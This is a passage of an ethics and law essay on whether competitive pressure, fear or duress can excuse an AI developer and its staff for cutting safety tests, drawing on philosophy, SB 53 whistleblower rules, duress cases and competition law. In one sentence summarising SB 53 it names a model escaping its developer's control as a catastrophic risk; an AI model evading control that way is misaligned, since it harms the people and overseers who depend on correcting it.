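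Rich does excuse a company when fear has spread widely enough among the people making the decision. If someone threatens all the workers in a factory one night, and they hand over explosives knowing that he'll use them on an empty building, their fear would probably excuse the company too, since nobody else was there to decide. Her real-life example is IG Farben, where everyone involved knew what might happen if they refused the Nazis, so fear could fill the directors' meetings without anyone mentioning it.

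On this account, a chief executive can have an excuse that her company lacks. Suppose, as before, that kidnappers threaten to kill her son within the hour unless the company releases its model. If she can order the release alone and can't reach anyone else, her excuse probably extends to the company. But if a safety director who doesn't know about the kidnapping must also approve the release, he can refuse. If he approves it without asking why the tests have stopped, she is still excused, but the company probably isn't.

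Rich's first reason is less convincing once the calm members learn what is going on. A safety director who knows about the boy can stop the release only by risking the boy's life, and reluctance to do that would itself be fear for another person. It also seems odd that a company would be easier to excuse if one frightened person can release a model than if a release requires two signatures. Rich would answer that companies can set up such checks and so have a responsibility to do it.

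### Fear without feeling

Collins divides emotions into parts. Someone who feels remorse for a lie judges that the lie was wrong, aims to make amends, intends to apologise, and has an unpleasant sensation, the pang. Collins argues that an organisation can have the judgement, the aim and the intention, which she calls the functional aspects of the emotion, even when none of its members has them. But it can't have a sensation that none of its members has.

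She asks whether organisations can have a duty to feel shame, remorse and guilt. We can also apply her division to fear. A developer's functional fear would consist of judging that the rival threatens it, aiming to survive and intending to launch first. Almost any company with a business plan would meet this definition.

Whether functional fear is enough to excuse a company depends on why fear excuses anyone. For Rich, fear excuses a person when it overrides their usual moral reasoning. But a company usually reasons by identifying a threat, setting an aim and making a plan, so functional fear would have to disrupt that process to resemble terror. An emergency rule could work rather like panic if it put the sales department in charge of releases as soon as a rival announced a launch date, and stopped safety reports from reaching the board. But somebody would have drafted that rule calmly,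 and Collins argues that organisations can control the functional side of their emotions, either at the time by directing their attention elsewhere or in advance by changing their norms.

Someone who thinks that fear excuses because it would be unfair to demand more may also require that the fear be felt. Blaming a terrified person is harsh partly because holding out would have been dreadful for her. If a company feels nothing, holding out may be dreadful for its staff, but not for the company. Collins gives some support for the view that feelings matter beyond improving conduct. She imagines that Tony Blair's cabinet has admitted that invading Iraq was an error and changed its procedures, and she thinks it would still be better if ministers also felt remorse. One of her reasons is that feeling remorse takes in the wronged person's standpoint more deeply than merely judging that someone has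 been wronged. If feeling adds something to remorse, it probably adds something to fear too.

Collins has since moved closer to Rich. In a passage of her book *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), quoted by the blogger Soyo_Kim in *Collins (2023) on Collective Guilt Feeling* (2025), she writes that organisations can literally feel guilt when their members feel it as members. Her paper *I, Volkswagen* (2022) argues that nobody can be blameworthy without a capacity for moral self-awareness, and that collectives have this capacity because they are made up of human beings. If a company can feel guilt through its members, it can presumably feel fear through them too. Critics would then have to ask, as Rich does, how many of its members were afraid and whether the others could have resisted.

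### Whether a company's survival matters

A company could instead plead that it had to survive, an excuse that doesn't require it to feel anything. On Silver and Garofalo's Hobbesian account, a company has an excuse if nothing protects it from its rivals and it must break a norm to secure its vital interests. But they point out that this tacitly assumes those interests matter morally. A chess program does everything it can to protect its king, and nobody would accept this as an excuse for harming someone.

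So the plea requires the company to have moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake. Most defenders of corporate responsibility don't go that far. List and Pettit and the philosophers Kendy Hess and Rita Manning deny that companies have rights of their own, because companies are not sentient. Tom Donaldson grants companies a few minimal rights, such as the right to exist and to hire employees, and Silver argued in 2019 that companies meet several theories' criteria for moral status. Silver and Garofalo don't try to settle the matter in their joint paper.

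Silver and Garofalo conclude that the excuse fails if companies have no moral status. A company that endangers people to save itself would then be putting something that doesn't matter for its own sake ahead of people who do. It also couldn't complain that blaming it is unfair, since it would have no claim to fair treatment.

The obvious reply is that the people in the company matter even if the company doesn't. One version of this reply is that the company's interests are really those of its owners or managers. But that undercuts the argument for treating the company as an agent, which relies on its interests differing from theirs. In a passage Silver and Garofalo quote, French says that companies pursue their goals "regardless of the transient self-interest of directors, managers, etc."

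Kavka holds another version, in which a company's right to defend itself comes from its members' right to defend themselves. Silver and Garofalo reply that the members' situation doesn't give them that right. The police protect them, and in many countries the state pays unemployment benefit and helps with retraining, so losing a job rarely threatens anyone's vital interests. They also reject the idea that a founder's life's work is itself a vital interest, which they say stretches the term implausibly far.

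This reply is weaker in countries where the safety net is thin, as they acknowledge. An engineer with a serious illness might lose her medical insurance along with her job. But the company could protect her insurance by setting aside money for it before closing. Her illness is a better reason to do that than to release a model that might injure other people.

The same account creates a difficulty for start-ups. Silver and Garofalo report that most theorists count a company as an agent only if it has a large staff or a suitably complex decision-making process. A start-up with eight employees and enough money for three months may be the developer closest to failing, but it is probably too small to have an excuse separate from its founders' own. A company with thousands of staff more easily counts as an agent, but it is usually in less danger of failing.

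Silver and Garofalo also worry that the public may lack the standing to blame a company even if it has no excuse. Someone who would have done the same thing would be a hypocrite to condemn it. And people who set up a fiercely competitive market, and enjoy its cheap products, share some responsibility for what it leads companies to do. Silver and Garofalo conclude that this puts companies in a situation equivalent to being excused.

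I think that goes too far. A politician who urged AI developers to hurry may lack the standing to blame one for cutting its tests, but if criminals used the developer's model to steal someone's hospital records, that person may have had no part in the race. Even the politician can still require the developer to finish the tests, since enforcing a safety standard doesn't depend on having the standing to blame.

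### If companies can't be blamed

*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), a note in the William & Mary Law Review Online, argues that companies are the wrong targets for criminal blame. In its view, defences like duress show that the law punishes people only for choices they make freely. It argues that free will requires a mind, which companies lack, so the law should stop prosecuting companies and pursue the people who freely chose the crime.

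The note discusses Hilton, a hotel company whose managers told a purchasing agent not to join a boycott of a supplier. He threatened the supplier anyway, out of personal pique, and the courts held the company criminally liable. Even when managers approve a crime, the note argues, the company is still acting on someone else's will, because it has no will apart from that of its people. On this view, a company is always in something like the position of a person under duress, compelled by its own staff.

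However, it is strange to count a company's directors as an outside force. They make its decisions by following its procedures, so they no more put it under duress than a person's brain puts her under duress. The board that voted condition by condition released a model that no director wanted released, which is a harder case for the note. If only people who intended the release can be blamed, there might be nobody to blame.

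The note's main example has a similar difficulty. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over the 2018 Camp Fire, which regulators traced to a badly maintained power line. The plea agreement limited its sentence to a $3.5 million fine, though it paid far more in civil penalties and settlements. Its equipment later started dozens more fires. The note fairly asks whom the fine deterred, when customers bore much of the cost. But it also says that almost none of the 23,000 employees, including the chief executive at the time, chose to neglect those particular wires. Prosecutors might look for years without finding anyone who did.

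Silver and Garofalo mention one of the main arguments for corporate responsibility. Sometimes a company has plainly done wrong although each person in it may have acted justifiably, and then nobody is responsible unless the company is. Philosophers call this a shortfall of responsibility. Excusing the company could bring the shortfall back, because if every employee has a defence and the company has one too, the people it harmed have nobody to blame.

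Tanguay-Renaud (2011), in *Puzzling About State Excuses as an Instance of Group Excuses*, considers this objection as it applies to states. He also weighs others, including that a state has no consciousness, that its interests may not have the right kind of value, and that people expect exceptional impartiality and composure of it. He allows that states may be real moral agents or fictions to which the law attributes the actions of officials. He concludes that states may still have some excuses, though not the same range as individuals.

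It is reasonable to expect companies to stay composed too, though less strictly. Companies write safety policies in calm periods so that they have something to follow under pressure. If a developer could set its policy aside because its board was frightened, the policy would be useless when it was most needed.

A company might also claim an exemption by saying it can no longer think about right and wrong at all. Niels de Haan argues in a 2023 paper listed on PhilArchive that a group which brings this incapacity on itself, even temporarily, isn't free of responsibility over time. A developer that sacked its safety staff in March couldn't plead in June that nobody there could judge whether a release was safe.

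### A developer that fears losing the race

Suppose people at the company in the eight-week case really are afraid. Staff have talked about the rival for weeks, and all five directors vote for the early release because they are frightened.

This meets Rich's requirement of pervasive fear better than The Right Guns did, but she means fear for the safety of people closely connected to the company, and these directors fear for its market share and perhaps their own careers. If they say they feared for the public because the rival's model was dangerous, they are making the lesser-evil argument, and evidence of how frightened they were won't support it.

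On Collins's original view, any fear belongs to the directors, and the company itself has only a judgement about its rival and a plan. Her analysis of remorse is more useful here than her remarks about feeling, because outsiders can check the functional side of remorse. A company that sincerely pleads an excuse should have adopted the aim of completing its tests next time and changed the procedure that let it drop them. If it says it acted out of fear but leaves its release procedure unchanged, it shows little sign of remorse.

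A company that uses its own survival as an excuse has to claim moral status. But a company that matters for its own sake might be able to complain when a competitor drives it out of business or its shareholders vote to wind it up, and few AI developers would want their competitors to have that complaint against them. A company that gives up the claim to moral status has to appeal to the harm to its staff instead, and must explain what they would lose that a redundancy payment couldn't cover.

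If companies can't be blameworthy agents, the company doesn't need an excuse, but it gains little from that. A regulator may still stop an unsafe release, just as it may ground an unsafe aircraft, without deciding whether anyone is to blame. Blame would instead fall on the directors who freely chose the release, and to be excused they would have to show what they personally stood to lose.

A company could plead ignorance more easily than fear. Brown, in *Group excuse from blameless ignorance*, argues that if groups are morally responsible, they can plausibly have this excuse just as individuals do. Her example is a government that says it didn't know how infectious a new variant of the coronavirus was. Ignorance doesn't require a physical reaction like a racing heart, and the excuse doesn't depend on whether the company deserves to survive. The company could fairly plead ignorance of a flaw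 in the model that eight weeks of careful testing would also have missed, but not of one that the cancelled tests would have found.

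## The employees and executives who carry out the decision

Excusing the company in the eight-week case doesn't by itself excuse the people who work there, because an excuse depends on facts about whoever claims it, such as what they knew and what they stood to lose. A developer two months from bankruptcy may employ an engineer with three job offers, and a rich developer may threaten to dismiss an engineer who needs her salary to pay rent.

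If an act is justified, the people who help with it are justified in helping. But each of them is still responsible for anything they do beyond that, so an engineer who certified tests that never took place lied even if the release was right.

Suppose three people carried out the release. The chief executive set the date. A testing manager cancelled the remaining six weeks of tests. An engineer had to sign a form certifying that the model was ready, and her supervisor told her the company would fire her if she refused.

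### Why employees are more secure than companies

Silver and Garofalo think an insecure market may give a company an excuse that most of its employees don't share, because the police and the welfare state protect employees even if they lose their jobs. Even someone who has put all her money into the company usually has other options if it fails.

They also criticise Kavka and Green for using managers as examples of people with this excuse. A manager who breaks a rule to save his company is acting on its behalf, and in most of these stories the company, not the manager, faces ruin. Anyone who wants to excuse the testing manager should therefore identify a threat to the manager himself.

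Silver and Garofalo allow that "Do X or else you're fired" may be a form of duress, and that workers may often have this excuse because employers have so much power over them. The engineer's situation looks more like duress than the chief executive's, since someone demanded a particular act from her and threatened her if she refused. English criminal courts would still reject the defence, because nobody threatened her life or safety. Outside court, the strength of her excuse depends largely on what losing the job would do to her.

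The engineer can also say, more plausibly than her company can, that someone else would have done it. The form needs only one signature, and her supervisor can ask a colleague to sign instead. But she would need to be fairly sure of that, because on the earlier figures dropping the tests adds 40 expected deaths a year. A refusal with a one-in-ten chance of making the company finish the tests would therefore save four lives a year on average. Few engineers have such figures, but one who works on safety tests knows roughly what the tests are for.

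### The manager's duty to the company

The testing manager may say that he owed it to the company to do what it needed. Silver and Garofalo suggest that if a company would be excused for acting wrongly, and doing so is in its interest, its managers may believe they have an obligation to act wrongly on its behalf. They would then have conflicting obligations. Silver and Garofalo leave open whether this conflict could justify what the managers do or gives them no defence at all.

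I doubt the conflict is as serious as it looks. An excused company has still acted wrongly, so it has no claim on anyone's help. If a frightened man robs a shop because a gangster has threatened him, people may excuse him, but his brother has no duty to drive the getaway car. The manager owes the company effort within the limits of what is right. He might run tests in parallel, or find out which could safely wait.

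Company law gives a manager who carries out an early release less support than he may expect. In Britain and the United States, directors must act in good faith in the company's interests and take reasonable care, and judges are generally reluctant to second-guess an honest and informed business decision. Finishing safety tests is easy to defend, since a harmful model can bring lawsuits and drive customers away. A chief executive who waits six weeks to finish them could disappoint her shareholders, but the law would rarely have obliged her to release early. A manager below the board has to follow lawful instructions, but his loyalty to the company doesn't require him to help it break the law.

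In California, cancelling the tests might break the law. Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis by LawAI, counts failing to follow it as a violation. If the framework included the eight weeks of testing, the manager may have exposed the company to a penalty of up to $1 million. If the eight weeks were only in a blog post, or the company was too small for the rule to apply, he broke a promise but probably not this law.

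### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* credits the political theorist Dennis Thompson with one of the first accounts of this "problem of many hands", which he described among government officials. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies it to computing, where the most visible cause of a failure is often far from the person who made the decision. For example, an engineer may give the final sign-off for a release on a date the chief executive chose.

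In *Excuses, excuses: moral agency and the professional identity of AI developers* (2025), Griffin, Brian Green (not the Green of the five conditions) and Welie argue that the AI industry depends on developers but unjustifiably treats them as marginal in moral decisions. They compare studies of what developers say about their work with the excuses that Thompson and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum associated with many hands. According to Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025), a news summary of the paper, developers appeal to intention, ignorance, compulsion and inevitability.

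People who appeal to intention say they are responsible only for the uses they intended their system to have. Devdiscourse reports that the paper calls this a fallacy, because anyone who foresees misuse should at least design against it. "Fallacy" seems too strong, since most people blame an intended harm more than a foreseen one. But the three people in the eight-week case are accused of being careless about the risk of a disaster, not of wanting one, and good intentions are no defense against that charge.

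The reply to employees who plead ignorance is that developers select and refine the data, so they are best placed to anticipate misuse. This is too sweeping for a large company, where someone who prepared the data may never have heard that the tests were cancelled and may have a complete excuse. The engineer doesn't have the same excuse, because she knew the tests were missing when she signed, even though she didn't know what they would have found.

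The paper responds to the claim of compulsion by arguing that developers often have more discretion than they admit. This is a strong reply to the manager. The chief executive ordered an immediate release, but unless she also told him to cancel the tests, he could have run them after the launch. If the tests worked equally well then and the company could still fix or withdraw the model, the extra risk would have lasted six weeks instead of a year, and the expected deaths in that year would have fallen from 40 to about five. He can cite her order to explain the release date, but not to explain why the tests never happened.

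Some developers say that harms such as bias and unemployment are an inevitable part of progress. One reply is that someone who expects a harm has more reason to reduce it. This is a good answer to a developer who did nothing, but a weaker one to a developer who did what she could and failed.

Griffin and colleagues also found that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role, but lack colleagues to discuss ethical choices with and often work in conditions that discourage them from acting on their views. If the engineer had nobody to ask, that is a reason to blame her somewhat less and her employer somewhat more. Studies like this are better evidence of which excuses developers give than of whether a particular excuse is true.

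### Refusing, reporting and resigning

Whether the engineer was compelled depends on what else she could have done. Griffin, who interviewed more than 40 developers for her doctorate, describes the options in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*. Developers can quit, become whistleblowers, or resort to "malicious compliance", which means doing a task badly or pretending it is technically impossible. The engineer might claim the model won't run reliably for another six weeks, but she would be deceiving colleagues who could check her claim.

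She could refuse. A section of California's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, forbids employers to retaliate against someone for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a state or federal statute. Her protection may therefore depend on where the company promised the eight weeks. If the promise was part of a framework that the law obliged the company to follow, she has a good claim. Otherwise, she would have to find another law that the release broke.

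She could also report the release. SB 53 added a section to the Labor Code that protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These protections make the threat of dismissal less frightening, though she might have to go to court to benefit from them.

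The danger is harder to report than a broken rule. LawAI explains that a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would meet the size requirement. But two weeks of tests had found nothing alarming, and the company cancelled the tests that might have identified a specific danger.

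Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. The company has to update the person who made the report every month and inform its directors every quarter, so the board might not learn of a report about an early launch until the model had been on sale for weeks. Contractors have less protection. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill was changed to remove them from the whistleblower provisions, although LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is small for a company with revenue of $500 million, but an employee can also sue for damages.

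The European Union's whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law. LawAI notes that, unlike SB 53, it also covers family members. That matters when both partners work in AI. But breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself a breach of EU law, so an engineer in Paris would have to identify a rule that the early release broke.

US federal law may change this in either direction. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November that a bill covering contractors and former employees was still pending. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, describes draft legislation, circulated by Anthropic, that would stop states from requiring developers to publish their safety plans. If Congress passed it, the engineer could lose the easiest violation to point to.

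Recent dismissals at OpenAI show how hard it is for employees to judge the risk of speaking up. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The three dispute this. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). SB 53's whistleblower section does not list outside evaluators like METR among the recipients of protected disclosures.

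An engineer deciding whether to sign a form might reasonably fear for her job after October, even though the public statements don't settle who is right. There is some evidence against that fear. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces a recent post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so. Wang had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, along with well over a thousand others, asking the American government to pace AI development.

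Some employees have accepted the cost of leaving. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published a letter demanding the right to warn the public. More recently, the Hugging Face attack contributed to the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). These cases show that some people can afford to leave, but employees who can't afford to resign rarely make the news.

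The evidence about employees' other job options is weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* claims that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable, so a company would rather negotiate with a dozen of them than lose them. Griffin says that whistleblowers often give up any future career. Both claims could be true, since a rival might hire a researcher who resigns quietly but avoid one who has gone to the Attorney General. The engineer who signs release forms may also be much easier to replace than a leading researcher. Her critics should ask what offers she had, how long her savings would last, and whether her right to stay in the country depended on her job.

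Competition can weaken an employee's excuse that she feared dismissal, even if it strengthens her company's case for weaker safety. The rivals that worry the chief executive are also the companies most likely to hire the company's engineers. A rival that tests even less would be a poor choice for someone who left because of safety concerns, but its offer would still make dismissal less frightening.

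### Seniority and pay

The threat of dismissal is a weaker excuse for more senior people, partly because their refusal achieves more. If the engineer refuses to sign, the company may lose an hour. If the testing manager refuses to cancel the tests, it may lose days, because his replacement would have to learn what the tests were for. If the chief executive decides to wait, the company will wait unless the board overrules her. Unless she has evidence that the board was ready to overrule her, she can't say that someone else would have gone ahead anyway.

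High pay usually makes dismissal easier to bear, but salary is only a rough guide to how hard losing a job would be. A well-paid engineer may have a sick child and a visa that expires with her job. The kind of money at stake also matters. Kokotajlo's shares had vested, so OpenAI was threatening to take away something he had already earned. A manager who complied to get a launch bonus was responding to an offer, and duress doesn't cover offers.

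Senior staff also take their jobs knowing that they might lose them in a dispute over safety. Rich's reason for expecting more firmness from companies than from individuals applies to them too, since people who accept power over others' safety, usually on favorable terms, take on extra responsibility for how they use it. It applies only weakly to a junior engineer who joined to write software and later found her name on a release form.

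The chief executive may be responsible for her own decision and also for the engineer's signature. When people excuse someone who acted under a threat, they usually blame whoever made the threat. If the chief executive approved the warning that the engineer would lose her job, or knew of it and let it stand, then a stronger excuse for the engineer means more blame for the chief executive.

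## What the developer did before and during the pressure

A company may be unable to use competitive pressure as an excuse if it helped create that pressure or knowingly exposed itself to it, just as a chief executive who threatens to fire an engineer can't cite the engineer's fear in her own defence. Lawyers call this prior fault, meaning a person's responsibility for the situation they offer as an excuse. What the company did once the pressure began also matters, because a company that tried to get rid of the pressure has a better claim to leniency than one that first mentioned it when critics asked.

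### Walking into the pressure

Hasan said he burgled a house because a violent man had threatened his family. Hasan knew the man through his own job as a driver and minder for an escort agency. According to e-lawresources' summary of *R v Hasan* for law students, the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction partly because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether Hasan foresaw threats to make him commit that type of crime. The House of Lords restored the conviction. Lord Bingham held that a person loses the defence of duress if he "voluntarily becomes or remains associated" with criminals when he knows, or ought to know, that they may compel him to do things, even if he does not foresee what those things will be.

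English judges have put some limits on this rule. In *Regina v Shepherd*, a 1987 case about a shoplifting gang, the Court of Appeal said the jury should have considered whether the defendant took the risk of another member's violence simply by joining. New Law Journal's *R v Ali* (2008) quotes a later ruling, under which the test is whether the defendant should have foreseen "compulsion by threats of violence", regardless of the occupation of the person making the threats.

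The Model Penal Code, whose wording the Hawaii Revised Statutes largely copy, has a more graduated rule. A defendant who recklessly put himself in a situation where duress was probable loses the defence altogether. If he was merely negligent, he loses it only for offences for which negligence is enough to convict.

Suppose that five years before the eight-week case, the company's founders published an essay warning that a race to build powerful AI would push developers to cut their safety tests, then raised money and joined the race. They couldn't claim that the pressure surprised them, and on Lord Bingham's approach it wouldn't matter that they failed to predict which rival would launch or which tests they would drop.

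But every business expects competitors, so if foreseeing competition were enough to remove the excuse, no company could ever use it. *Shepherd* suggests a better distinction, because joining a shoplifting gang doesn't always mean accepting the risk of violence. Likewise, founding a company doesn't always mean accepting the risk of pressure to endanger strangers, but the founders' essay shows that they expected that kind of pressure. A founder who started out selling accounting software and moved into advanced AI without much thought would be less at fault, though critics could say she should have foreseen the pressure.

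Investors who read the essay and funded the company anyway are in a similar position to the founders. If they then demanded that revenue double by March, they also helped create the pressure and can hardly plead it as an excuse. Lord Bingham's word "remains" is relevant here too, because even if nobody could have predicted a race when the company began, its founders and investors could have reconsidered at each new funding round.

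### Joining to make the race safer

The founders will probably answer that the race was going to happen with or without them, and that they joined it to make it safer. This resembles the lesser-evil argument for an early release, but it defends the earlier decision to start the company. It is a good answer if it is true, because recklessness in American criminal law means consciously taking a substantial risk without justification, so people who had a good enough reason to expose themselves to pressure weren't reckless.

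The founders' reason for joining was that they would behave better than others under pressure, and they said a careful company could withstand a rival launching a comparable model. A doctor who volunteers at a hospital full of plague patients isn't at fault for exposing herself to infection. But if she leaves in the first week because the patients are infectious, people will question why she volunteered. The founders can defend their decision to join by pointing to the eight weeks of testing, but they lose much of that defence once the company drops the tests.

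The founders would have a better excuse if the pressure went well beyond what they had prepared for. Suppose they had raised enough money to cover a three-month delay and written into their investors' contracts that safety tests could postpone any launch. If their bank then collapsed the same week the rival announced its model, few people would say they had brought the crisis on themselves. Founders who made no such preparations would find it much harder to explain why they thought their company would hold out when others didn't.

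A company can also be at fault much nearer to the release. Suppose its model was ready for testing on 1 June, but the tests didn't start until 29 June because the staff responsible for them were preparing a demonstration for investors. Two weeks later the rival's plans became known and the chief executive released the model. If the tests had begun on time, the company would have finished six weeks of them by then instead of two. If each missing week of testing adds equally to the danger, about 27 of the 40 expected deaths a year come from the company's four-week delay, and the rival's launch accounts for at most the other 13.

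### Heath's lobbying condition

A company already under competitive pressure can still try to remove it. In the 2018 paper that Silver and Garofalo discuss, Heath would accept competition as an excuse only if the company had lobbied for rules that would remove the need to behave badly. By this standard, the paper manufacturers that burned more fossil fuel to avoid bankruptcy would have an excuse only if they had also asked legislators to close the loopholes that rewarded them for doing so.

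The condition is a sensible test of whether competition was really the obstacle, since a developer that wants the pressure gone should welcome a rule that binds everyone. Lobbying also leaves a record that outsiders can check, unlike a chief executive's thoughts.

Passing a law takes years and a rival can launch within days, so a letter to a senator in the week of the release counts for little. Critics should look at what the company asked for while there was still time to get it. They should also expect less of a start-up with eight employees than of a company that employs lobbyists in several capitals. The start-up might only answer a public consultation.

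Lobbying doesn't make the model safer. If the chief executive had spent ten years campaigning for mandatory tests and then released her model after two weeks, people would still face the same 40 expected deaths a year. Her campaign would be evidence that she wanted to do right, but not that closing the company was too much to ask when so many lives were at stake. Heath's condition is best read as something a company must meet before critics consider its excuse, and they would still have to weigh the size of the danger.

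### Complaining to the authorities

European judges have applied a related idea to companies that joined a cartel. In 1989 the European Commission fined 14 producers of welded steel mesh, which builders use to reinforce concrete, for fixing prices and sharing out markets between 1980 and 1985. It fined one of them, then called Tréfilarbed, 1.143 million ecus, the euro's predecessor. Tréfilarbed admitted going to the cartel's meetings in France but said it went only because the French producers had put considerable pressure on it.

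According to the summary published with the Court of First Instance's *Tréfileurope Sales SARL v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), a company that helps to fix prices and quotas can't use pressure from the other participants as a defence, because it could have complained to the authorities instead of taking part. The judges applied the same rule to a French producer on the same day, in *Sotralentz SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1995). In 1983 Tréfilarbed complained in a telex to a representative of the steelmaker Sacilor that "they forced our hand", but a complaint inside the industry didn't give the authorities a chance to help.

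The cases apply only partly to AI developers. The steel companies were under pressure to cooperate with their rivals, but the chief executive is under pressure to beat hers. The cartel's pressure was also part of an illegal scheme, so Tréfilarbed had something to report. A rival that launches a model after proper tests has done nothing unlawful, so a regulator could not act against it.

The chief executive would be much closer to Tréfilarbed's position if her rival were breaking the law. Suppose she knew that it had ignored a safety framework that California's SB 53 required it to follow. She could report the rival to the state's Attorney General instead of copying it. If she kept quiet and cut her own tests, she would be relying on misconduct she had done nothing to stop. Where no law covers the rival's conduct, she can only ask for one, as Heath's condition requires.

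### Why DuPont changed sides

The American chemical company DuPont is a well-known example of a company asking for stricter rules on its own product. DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and had lobbied for decades against regulating them. According to *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* (Grey, 2017), it once warned the US Senate that restrictions would cause "tremendous economic dislocation". In March 1988 it abruptly announced that it wanted a complete worldwide phase-out. European producers kept resisting, but the Montreal Protocol and later treaties ended production.

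DuPont had already invested in cleaner substitutes, so a ban could help it win customers from competitors that hadn't. Regulators were about to abolish 70 per cent of a market worth $3 billion a year, and Joseph Glass, a DuPont director, saw "tremendous market potential" in it. DuPont also pressed for controls as strong and as international as possible, which would apply to its European rivals too.

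Grey's model shows how this could work. Two identical firms each decide whether to pay for a clean technology, and a government then sets a tax on pollution, which the firms can influence with political donations. Under some conditions one firm goes clean and lobbies for a high tax, because the tax moves customers to it from the firm that stayed dirty. The tax ends up higher than the damage from pollution alone would warrant. Even so, society is better off in the model whenever lobbying causes a firm to go clean. Grey claims only that profit was probably one of DuPont's motives.

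So a company can meet Heath's condition for selfish reasons. That needn't count against it, since the condition is about whether the company tried to remove the pressure, and the public gains from a good rule whoever asked for it. But lobbying is therefore weak evidence of a company's good intentions, particularly when the rule would hurt its rivals more than itself.

A developer might gain in a way that DuPont couldn't. Suppose the chief executive releases her model after two weeks of testing, then calls for a law requiring eight weeks for every future release. If the law passes quickly, it will hold back competitors that haven't launched yet and protect the lead she won by cutting her own tests short. One way to judge her support is to ask whether the rule would also apply to the model she has already released. If she wants it to, she is accepting a burden herself, because she would have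 to run the missing six weeks of tests.

### Calls for regulation in 2026

If the American government paced AI development, as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks, the pressure on American developers could ease, because their American rivals would have to slow down too. Employees who signed the letter can cite it in their own defence, but it doesn't help their employers. To use the same defence, a company would have to endorse the request itself and lobby for it. It would also have to say what it wants done about rivals abroad, as DuPont did when it pushed for international controls.

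OpenAI's proposed starting point for shared safety standards is a step towards meeting Heath's condition, but companies can agree for years that standards are needed without accepting any particular one. How a company responds to an actual bill is more informative. Critics can compare its public statements with the amendments it requested, the positions of the trade associations it pays, and whether it supported the final version.

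The draft federal legislation that Wiblin attributes to Anthropic would remove state rules that bind its competitors. Under Heath's condition, this counts against the company unless the draft replaces them with rules at least as strict. A single federal law could relieve competitive pressure better than a patchwork of state laws, because it would cover every American developer. A company can honestly oppose a badly written bill if it can point to a better one that it supports.

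Heath's condition calls for a common minimum, or at least an honest effort to get one. Supporting a law like SB 53 would not be enough to meet it, because developers write their own safety frameworks under that law. If the chief executive's framework promises eight weeks of tests and her rival's promises two, both can obey the law, and she will still lose customers by waiting. The law makes it harder for her to break her promise but doesn't require her rival to match it.

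### Agreeing to slow down

Instead of waiting for legislators, the chief executive could call her rival and propose that both companies finish eight weeks of tests before launching. If the rival agreed, neither company would lose customers to the other. But competition law makes this dangerous, even when both companies want to protect the public.

Claassen and Gerbrandy (2018) explain in *Doing Good Together* that Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including agreements to limit production. An exception covers agreements that improve production or promote technical progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The European Commission has mostly interpreted "benefit" as consumer welfare, such as lower prices and better products.

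That interpretation has caused trouble for agreements with good aims. Dutch energy companies planned to close coal-fired power stations together, which would have cut pollution, but the resulting rise in electricity prices counted against the plan under competition law. Food companies and supermarkets ran into similar objections when they agreed to phase out chicken raised in poor conditions. City-centre supermarkets in Britain might have reduced binge drinking by jointly limiting sales of cheap drinks, but that agreement would also have been anticompetitive. Any shop that limited sales alone would have lost customers.

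Claassen and Gerbrandy give several reasons why such benefits are hard to count. The benefits are difficult to price, regulators generally look only at the short term, and they don't usually consider benefits to people other than the customers who pay more. All of these reasons would count against a joint delay by AI developers. Customers would get a new model six weeks later, which is easy to measure. The benefit would be a smaller chance of a disaster at some unknown date, and many of the people protected might never have used the model.

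Keeping the agreement informal wouldn't protect the companies. In the steel mesh cases, the Court of First Instance counted a "gentlemen's agreement" as an agreement if it faithfully expressed the companies' joint intention. A company could also be liable for attending meetings about prices and saying nothing, unless it publicly distanced itself from the outcome. Ignoring the agreed quotas afterwards was no defence. An earlier suggestion was that the chief executive could publicly offer to keep to eight weeks if two or three rivals moved to four. If they accepted, a regulator might treat the offer and the replies as an agreement. She would be safer making the proposal to the regulator and asking it to consult her rivals.

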